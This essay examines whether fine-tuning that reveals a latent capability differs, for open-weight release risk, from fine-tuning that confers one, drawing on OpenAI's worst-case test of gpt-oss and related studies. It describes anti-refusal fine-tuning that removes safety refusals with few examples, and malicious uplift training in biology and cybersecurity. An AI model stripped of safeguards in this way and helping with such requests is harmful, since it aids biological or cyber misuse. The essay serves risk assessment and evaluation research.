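# Does it matter for open-weight risk whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or confers it?

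## The distinction, and the argument that it makes no difference to risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set them first by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and then by fine-tuning, which is further training by examples or by reward. Developers use fine-tuning to make a chatbot follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can also use it to undo that training, or to train the model to do something its developer never intended.

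According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, nobody can recall published weights, and monitoring their use is harder than with a closed model. A developer therefore has to judge before release what other people might turn the model into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that judging the worst case requires studying malicious fine-tuning, which means training the model as an adversary might, to remove its refusals or increase its dangerous abilities.

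Suppose a developer runs such a test, and the fine-tuned model does something dangerous that the original did not. The training either brought out an ability the model already had or gave it a new one. On one view, this distinction doesn't matter for judging the risk of release, provided an adversary can get the ability cheaply either way.

### Two models and one language

Two hypothetical models have the same size and general skill. The developer of the first pretrained it on web text that included plenty of Estonian, then fine-tuned it to write only in English. The developer of the second removed every Estonian page from the web text before pretraining. A user who asks either model for a letter in Estonian gets English.

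Now someone fine-tunes both models on Estonian letters. The English-only model needs to learn little more than to stop writing only in English. Fine-tuning *reveals* its ability, which means it makes the model reliably show something it could already do. Researchers also say that fine-tuning "elicits" or "surfaces" the ability. Before the training, they call it a latent capability, meaning one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. The model that was never trained on Estonian has to learn the vocabulary and grammar from the letters. Fine-tuning *confers* the ability on this model, and researchers also say that it "teaches" or "creates" the ability.

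Real experiments have produced results close to both halves of the example. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose pretraining text was more than 90% English. They first used 3,200 English conversations, then repeated the fine-tuning with some of these replaced by conversations in other languages. Swapping in 200 conversations in a single other language made the model's answers markedly more helpful across many non-English languages, and swapping in 200 more in a further language brought the scores to a plateau. The gains extended to languages absent from the fine-tuning data, but not to languages such as Icelandic, which were very rare in the pretraining text. In those languages, the outputs looked convincing at first but were mostly nonsense.

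For a language like that, someone has to supply the training text. Kuulmets, Purason and colleagues (2024) did this for Estonian in *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer*. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on up to five billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with three quarters of the documents in Estonian. That is roughly as much text as Llama 2's original training data contained in German or French. The extra training took 1,184 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the instruction tuning that followed. A version with added translation practice scored 26.9 on a standard measure of English-to-Estonian translation, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 28.5. The extra pretraining did not confer the whole capability, since Llama 2 could already manage some Estonian after instruction tuning alone. Most real cases probably also involve some revealing and some conferring.

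*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal measure of the difference. According to the paper, a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical behaviour before training, and accuracy can rise with more data in either case. The difference matters because a latent ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. The barrier is higher and more predictable when someone must teach the model the ability.

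### The "wrapper" finding

Early evidence encouraged researchers to expect latent abilities in models that seemed to lack them. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning produces new abilities or mostly changes the use of old ones, and built models small enough to inspect internally. One had learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string. They fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using data in which b often occurred exactly once more than a. A model that had hardly practised counting b in pretraining could get the right answer on such strings by counting a and adding one.

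The network took the shortcut, and its ability to count a's returned when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons. They called the thin learned adjustment a "wrapper" because the old ability was still there and fine-tuning had changed only what the model did with it.

The researchers then tried something closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models to write simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They also pretrained a control model on stories without twists. Under one of the suppression methods, the suppressed model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. The researchers then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the suppressed model reached 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, the suppressed model was at 69% or 81% and the control at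 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact gaps.

These results became a standard reason to distrust fine-tuning as a way of deleting dangerous abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models pretrained without dangerous material, quotes the wrapper finding at the start. But the finding is narrower than its reputation suggests. Jain and colleagues used tiny models and artificial tasks, and they counted training as fine-tuning only if it used a smaller dataset and a much lower learning rate than pretraining. In some of their tests, a higher rate did change the underlying computation. The finding also concerns what fine-tuning fails to remove, so it leaves open how much a determined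 person could add.

The story experiment can also support either side of this dispute. A model's history matters after 30 steps, but by 3,000 steps either history leads to much the same model.

### The argument in steps

The case for ignoring the distinction has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The harm a person can do with a model depends on what the model does once that person has modified it.
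2. Whoever holds the weights can modify them.
3. The cost of reaching the dangerous capability is low, whether fine-tuning reveals it or confers it.
4. So, once the cost is fixed, the label "revealed" or "conferred" adds no further information about harm.

"Cost" here means the money, data, computing power and skill that a given actor needs to get a model to perform at a stated level.

Few people dispute the opening premise, and developers have begun to write it into their rules. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They consider the released version's behaviour the wrong thing to measure because users are free to modify the model.

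Anyone who has a model's weights can modify them, almost by definition. This would matter less if developers could make harmful modifications fail, but they cannot yet do so reliably. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Protective techniques can at most make this onerous.

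The argument then depends on the premise about cost, for which the evidence is lopsided. Removing refusals takes little data or money. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed protections that developers had designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. A policy paper, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), cites earlier work that broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a model that refuses a request may already be able to fulfil it, so these figures measure only the cost of revealing a capability. They don't show how much it would cost to supply knowledge that a model lacks.

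The amount of training needed to confer a capability varies a great deal. In a harmless experiment where little was needed, *Nothing from Something* (2026) pretrained a small language model on text with the number zero filtered out, then trained it on problems of which only a few involved zero. With 64 such examples the model solved more than 60% of new problems involving zero, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. A network of the same size with no language pretraining also improved, but consistently needed more examples. Conferring Estonian took more work. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra pretraining by Kuulmets and colleagues would cost about $2,400, roughly fifteen times the $160 for instruction tuning, though a hobbyist could afford either. A dangerous specialist skill could cost much more to confer than a language for which billions of words of text already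 exist, but the results for zero and Estonian don't show whether it would.

The difficulty of fine-tuning also depends on who is doing it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who modify nothing, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They note that fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But they add that a capable team can modify a model once and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download. This favours the argument, because the relevant measure is then how much effort the modification takes for the most capable actor willing to share it.

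The conclusion that the distinction makes no difference to risk is therefore conditional, and its defenders should say so. When both routes are cheap, a risk assessor learns nothing more from knowing which one an adversary took. But if revealing a capability costs $200 and conferring it costs $20 million, the distinction matters a great deal in practice, because it indicates who could obtain the capability.

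### A worked example

Low cost alone does not make a release dangerous, since the same ability may be available elsewhere for the same price. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) list its six steps: specify the threat, analyse the risk that exists without open models, analyse existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, judge how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. None of the steps involves identifying where a model's ability came from. OpenAI reasoned similarly in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), comparing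 maliciously fine-tuned versions of its own open-weight model with existing models.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new open-weight model, and testers find that fine-tuning brings it to some dangerous capability for $1,000. The testers can learn very little from this figure alone, so they try to bring an older public model to the same level.

Suppose $1,000 of fine-tuning also gives the older model the capability. The capability then comes from the training data, which would produce it in any reasonably competent model. Anyone with $1,000 could already have had it before the release, so the release adds almost nothing. Now suppose the capability is latent only in the new model, and the older one needs $1,000,000 of training to match it. The release then puts the capability within reach of everyone whose budget lies between those two sums. If 400 people who would misuse it can spend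 $1,000, and only three of them can spend $1,000,000, the release raises the number of people able to misuse it from three to 400.

The release was harmless when the data conferred the ability, and harmful when fine-tuning revealed a latent one. Someone who thinks origin matters will see this as support. The reply is that the two costs fully explain the difference, and that the match with origin is an accident of the cases chosen. The match does not hold in two more cases.

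| What fine-tuning does to the new model | Cost with the new model | Cost with the older model | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confers the ability; the data would do the same for either model | $1,000 | $1,000 | Almost nothing |
| Reveals an ability latent only in the new model | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Much |
| Reveals an ability latent in both models | $1,000 | $1,000 | Almost nothing |
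| Confers the ability on a new model that learns far faster than the older one | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Much |

A revealed ability can add no risk if the older model had the same hidden ability, while a conferred ability can add a great deal if only the new model learns it cheaply. In every row, the last column depends on the two costs, not on the label. Given those costs, harm is therefore independent of whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or conferred it.

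This is the argument's best point, and it also addresses much of the case for the distinction. Donoway and colleagues expect latent abilities to take less effort to obtain. A defender of the argument can agree, and add that a capability's origin is therefore useful for estimating that effort until someone measures it directly. A similar reply applies to Tse and colleagues' remark that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. That is true, but the user can still try to teach it, so the value of keeping it out of pretraining depends on how much more effort teaching it takes than reactivating it would.

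The argument's weak point is measurement, because it depends on two costs and testing the new model gives only one. The other is the cost of the cheapest alternative available anywhere to an adversary whom nobody can observe. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and two years later Tse and colleagues still find that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools. While the second cost is unknown, even indirect evidence about it is useful.

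The baseline also moves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose, using the invented figures, that ten successive releases each halve the cost of the capability. No single step looks alarming, but together they cut the cost from $1,000,000 to just under $1,000. Asking whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred each ability would not catch this cumulative drop either. To catch it, a pair of costs needs a date and a fixed point of comparison.

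### Training toward the test

So far "the capability" has meant something a model either has or lacks at a stated level. In practice, a developer infers whether the model has it from a score, and alignment researchers who discuss evaluations online have two conflicting intuitions about scores after fine-tuning.

One intuition is that enough training will saturate any test. If a model were fine-tuned on a billion tokens of virology papers, its score on a test of virology knowledge would very likely jump. The score might jump even if the same papers had been in the pretraining data, because the model would have been trained on them more recently. In that case it is hard to say whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or conferred one. If every model passes after this kind of training, the test no longer distinguishes the dangerous models from the rest.

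The opposing intuition is that people who obtain weights because they want help with a task will train the model on that task. An evaluator who skips this training because it would raise the score has measured a model that no serious adversary would use.

Much of the conflict disappears once the evaluator decides what the score is for. If a company will run a model on its own servers and allow no fine-tuning, the relevant score is that of the model as deployed. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, the test should include fine-tuning under the service's restrictions. This matters because the ten-example attack described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* worked through OpenAI's paid service as well as on Llama 2. For weights that a developer plans to publish, or that a thief might take, the evaluator has to train the model on the task much as an adversary would.

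The worry about saturation still applies, but more narrowly. If the new model and an older one both saturate the test after the same $1,000 of training, comparing costs correctly shows that the new release adds little. But a rule of "no release if any amount of fine-tuning yields a passing score" would block nearly everything, so such a rule needs a limit on cost. A passing score may also mean less after the model has been trained on the test's subject, because a model could learn to answer virology questions without becoming much more useful to someone in a laboratory. The argument's opening premise is about what the modified model does, which a test score measures only indirectly.

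Someone who fully accepts the argument about risk may still want the distinction for other purposes, and its defenders name four. The first is assigning responsibility. If someone causes harm with a modified model, it may matter whether the original developer built the ability in or a person or company that later modified the model added it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability for modified models as unresolved. The second is comparing models, because a score after fine-tuning reflects both the model and the training data, and anyone ranking models has to separate the two. The third is applying capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which developers and regulators require added safeguards or bar release. They must decide whether an ability that the testers' own training supplied counts toward a threshold. The fourth is avoiding overclaiming. If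 experimenters taught a model a dangerous ability, it is false to say that the model "had" the ability all along, and people who decide on releases may act on that claim.

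## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published the same day, describes how Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model before the release to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to find out what an adversary could do with the weights after release, and they kept the fine-tuned versions private. The study is probably the clearest example of a developer acting on the view that a capability's origin doesn't affect risk.

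OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. Could an adversary fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity? And would releasing it significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models? "High" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The first question concerns the absolute level of danger, and the second concerns marginal risk relative to other open models. OpenAI could answer both without knowing whether fine-tuning had revealed an ability or conferred it.

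### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This adversary could do a lot of further training, but lacked the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch. To estimate what it could achieve, they used OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning (training by reward). Few real adversaries are likely to have software as good.

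The difference between modifying a model and building one is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for the Estonian experiment, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Data, staff and failed attempts would add a lot to that. Still, an adversary near the top of the assumed budget would lack expertise more than computing power, and could afford far more additional pretraining than the researchers tried.

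OpenAI used two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI then used domain-specific training to try to raise the model's ability in one field. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on security puzzles to solve at a computer terminal. Anti-refusal training can only reveal what a model already knows, whereas domain-specific training might confer an ability or might bring out knowledge that the model had but used badly.

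The Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out. They considered the model far from High in that category and thought further fine-tuning unlikely to help much.

### Biology results

Removing the refusals was easy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that anti-refusal training cut refusal rates on unsafe prompts to near 0% without lowering scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other people soon removed the refusals from the released weights too, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that hundreds of such versions have appeared.

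OpenAI then ran four biology tests of its own. It compared the fine-tuned model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. The table gives percentage scores on three of these tests. The model scores come from a machine-written summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website Papernotes, and the expert scores come from OpenAI.

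| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | All biology training, with browsing | o3 with browsing | Best rival open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

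The fourth test used multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. All the models beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 in the paper but about a point below it in the summary's table. A gap that small means little either way, because some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide.

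The fine-tuned model did very well at answering questions in writing, but much worse at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. It still scored below the experts on both protocol tests after training aimed at that weakness. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though not on every test.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and manual probing. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model generally beat DeepSeek's on these, but was less reliable and showed less depth than o3.

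### Cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity tests were of two types. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a flaw in a program or system to find hidden text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole multi-step attack on an emulated network. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error, and left it three percentage points below o3's. The model had 12 attempts at each challenge, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws but would be conspicuous on a live system. On the five cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints.

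Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several next steps. Neither raised its score by more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that are not specific to security. The researchers were not surprised that some extra practice on security puzzles made little difference, because the model had already been trained extensively to work independently.

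### Lost refusals and added ability

The researchers attribute the biology gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater biological ability. They do not say how much each contributed, but when explaining the weak cybersecurity results, they write that most of the improvement in biology came from anti-refusal training and the browsing tool.

The scores in the table fit that remark. On the questions about biological threats, removing refusals raised the model's score from zero to 62.5%, and all the other biology training and tools added nine points. The model had never refused ProtocolQA questions, and the whole programme raised its score there by 1.7 points. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tasks either, so in both cases fine-tuning could help only by improving the model's skill, and it achieved little.

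Browsing doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between revealing a capability and conferring one. A model that looks up an answer couldn't have given it without browsing, and may still be unable to afterwards, but the user gets the answer. This supports the argument that a capability's origin is irrelevant, because an adversary cares about what the model and its tools can do together.

OpenAI could make its decision without knowing how much of the gain came from lost refusals. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The fine-tuned model's scores, and so the group's grounds for its conclusion, would have been the same whether lost refusals had produced all of the gain or none of it.

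Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or confers it does matter for predicting who will get that ability. Hundreds of refusal-free versions of gpt-oss are already in circulation, so almost anyone can use an ability that appears once the refusals are gone. Most people can't get an ability that requires specialist data and a seven-figure budget, at least until someone publishes the result. Wallace and colleagues tested what a rich adversary could achieve, but they didn't measure how the score rises with spending. OpenAI left estimates of the cost of adversarial fine-tuning for later work.

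The study therefore supports the argument only in part. It shows a developer using the modified model's performance as the measure of risk, and it confirms that refusals are easy to remove, but it does not show that a dangerous ability is easy to confer. If anything, the protocol and cybersecurity results suggest that conferring one was hard, at least by reinforcement learning on a model that had already undergone a lot of it.

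### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned during pretraining. It removed some hazardous material from the pretraining text with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and it cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. If a model's biological ability depends closely on how much biology is in its training data, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

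To check, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not made the same cut to o4-mini's biology data. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models scored similarly on biology tests, so gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability predicted. The researchers concluded that filtering had brought no easy gain in safety. They added that an adversary might therefore gain little, at least quickly, from giving gpt-oss extra pretraining on biology.

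That second inference is weak. A fact that appears in 100 documents still appears in about 50 after the cut, and a large model may learn it just as well. The result shows that halving the data made little difference, but not what happens when a topic is absent. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training that affect biology performance, which could have hidden an effect of the cut. A controlled test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the full data and one with half.

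*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out might achieve more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world, and practice at reasoning does not supply missing facts. Kuulmets and colleagues used additional pretraining to teach Llama 2 most of its Estonian. OpenAI did not try it on gpt-oss, so its worst-case study left the most obvious way of conferring biological knowledge untested.

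### Untrained rivals

The comparison with other open models was unequal. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to maximise its dangerous abilities, but did not do the same to DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. They did use special prompts to get past those models' refusals. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what an open model could do with a browser. They say they underestimate the worst the rival models could do.

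Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals if anything overstates its marginal risk, which supports the claim that this risk is small. An adversary can always use a rival model unmodified, so further training can only add to what that model offers. On the unpublished protocols, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% and the best unmodified rival 18.4%, a lead of 7.3 points. If the same training had raised the rival's score by the 2.7 points that gpt-oss gained, the lead would have shrunk to 4.6 points. Giving every model equal training would remove the guesswork, but the researchers lacked the capacity to do it.

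This defence assumes that the score for gpt-oss is close to the model's real maximum. The researchers say it might not be, because their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they added no pretraining. If a better-equipped team could gain another ten points with gpt-oss but only two with its rival, the true lead would be eight points wider than the measured one. The unequal comparison overstates the lead, incomplete training may understate it, and nobody knows which error is larger. The claim that the marginal risk is small is reasonable for the methods OpenAI tried, but less certain for the worst case.

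Scores also don't measure the cost of the hardware a model needs. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival model with the same score needs several such GPUs, gpt-oss makes the same ability available to people who can't afford the rival's hardware, and comparing scores would miss this added risk. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure.

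The result also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and their scores supported the conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio ran its tests too early to include them. If OpenAI had released the same weights a few weeks sooner, the measured marginal risk would have been higher. The researchers share the worry that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

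In the August 2025 abstract, the researchers wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They later removed this statement as well, and in the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude only that the net new harm from the release is limited.

### What the reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, built a new protocol test from material that was not online, and updated an old virology test.

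OpenAI turned down the other three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little further gain from this. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information. The third concerned adversaries who use a closed model where it answers and an open one where it refuses. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests, so testing this combination would reveal little about malicious tasks.

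METR (2025) later published its own account, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. METR says the approval requirement did not alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and had not asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and rated six as urgent. It thinks OpenAI implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth.

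One of the five bears directly on the distinction between revealing and conferring a capability. METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and to say which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing separate results for the version with only its refusals removed. METR, in reviewing the quality of a worst-case test, thus wanted some of the information that the argument treats as irrelevant. This is consistent with the argument, because a low score caused by refusals understates what the model can do, and an evaluator has to rule that out before trusting the score.

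In its sixth urgent recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. It pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one, ProtocolQA, out of four, so a great deal depended on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but cannot tell how far below High either model was.

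METR also identifies a scenario that OpenAI's assumptions excluded. A biology company with more resources than the assumed adversary might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone else could then misuse a capability that they could never have added themselves. If it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or confers it, this is the most serious omission, because a worst-case test should then include the richest actor likely to share a modified model.

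### Since the 2025 results

The scores are for models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a lot since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, and found that it exceeded all the expert human scores on its knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a later closed model's score on the virology test as about 54%, compared with the expert average of 22% given by Wallace and colleagues.

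Cybersecurity capabilities changed even faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company warned the following month that its coming models would probably pose a "high" risk. Axios adds that models had become able to work on their own for longer. Poor independent work had limited gpt-oss, and a better general model can evidently overcome that weakness even though specialised fine-tuning did not.

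Open models have followed closed ones closely, and according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, they have caught up in capability. The finding that a maliciously fine-tuned open model falls short of High therefore can't be assumed to hold for the models people can download now, and each new release needs its own test.

It is unclear how many developers repeated OpenAI's test for their 2026 releases. Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends this kind of assessment, but that does not show that Z.AI carried one out. The Centre for Future Generations notes that developers decide on open-weight releases by their own judgment, without shared standards. The Next Web reports that the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models does not yet cover open ones.

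Once the weights are public, outside researchers can do the easier half of the test, which is removing the safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues did this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and measured how much more capable the modified versions were in dangerous areas of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The difference grew with model size, so testing only the released versions would have underestimated the dangerous capabilities of the largest models most. But removing safeguards only reveals what a model can already do, and the results come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

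## How much information it takes to reveal or to teach an ability

One argument is that a capability's origin is redundant once an assessor knows what resources it takes to obtain the capability. Assessors seldom know this, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not measure it. Donoway and colleagues argue that origin predicts what resources it will take, because a model needs far less information from training to show an ability it already has than to learn a new one.

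### Training a handful of numbers

Limiting how many of a model's parameters can change limits how much fine-tuning can teach it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, reports experiments in which only a few randomly chosen parameters were trained and the rest were frozen. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned version. If those two models scored 20% and 80%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, model families and model sizes.

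A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two lines of plain text. That is too little to hold the facts of a subject, so most of what the models needed must already have been in the frozen parameters. The paper presents its figures as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer. It describes the method only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

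In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes) on top of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. But the paper also cites other researchers' tests in which the untrained model scored 88.2%, which would make the gain less than four points. The 12-point difference between the two scores for the untrained model suggests that prompting and answer format account for part of the larger gain. The result on a wider set of maths tests is more reliable. The average score rose from 40.3% to 53.2% with 196 trained parameters, and reached 55.2% when other researchers trained all 7.6 billion.

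Training 13 parameters on worked solutions raised the GSM8K score only to 83%, and this method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a worked solution has to absorb all of it, including irrelevant details of wording, whereas a reward only marks an attempt as right or wrong. Both methods started from the same model and aimed at the same ability, so whether the model already had that ability can't explain the difference.

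A small update can also take a lot of computing. The model had to write 90,000 solutions to set 13 numbers, making four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes.

### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters gives only an upper limit on the information that training adds. Donoway and colleagues tried to measure the actual amount with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL).

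The calculation starts from the model's loss on an example, which measures how badly the model predicted the right answer. In bits, the loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and certainty gives 0 bits. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on that example.
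2. Train on the example, move to the next, and continue to the end of the data.
3. Finish the training, with further passes through the data if they help, and measure the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.
4. Subtract this final loss from each recorded loss, and add up the differences.

With *ℓᵢ* for the loss on example *i* before the update and *L* for the final test loss, this gives:

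EDL = (*ℓ*₁ − *L*) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*) + … + (*ℓₙ* − *L*)

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits the better the model predicts them, and after each answer both train their copies on it in the same way. The recorded losses add up to the length of Alice's message. After training, Bob still needs *L* bits for each new answer. The EDL is the part of the message that went into improving the model's predictions of new answers.

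Suppose that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples lowers a model's loss from 2 bits to 0.2, so that the probability of the right answer rises from 25% to about 87%. If the whole drop happens after the first example, only that example contributes to the EDL, which is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. If the loss instead falls evenly over the 1,000 examples, it averages 1.1 bits, which is 0.9 bits above the final loss, so the EDL is about 900 bits. The model starts and finishes at the same loss in both cases, but in the second it has absorbed about 500 times as much information.

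A single example can be enough to reveal an ability when the model lacks only a clue about what the user wants. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might sensibly reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example with a number for an answer shows that the user wants a number, without teaching the model any arithmetic.

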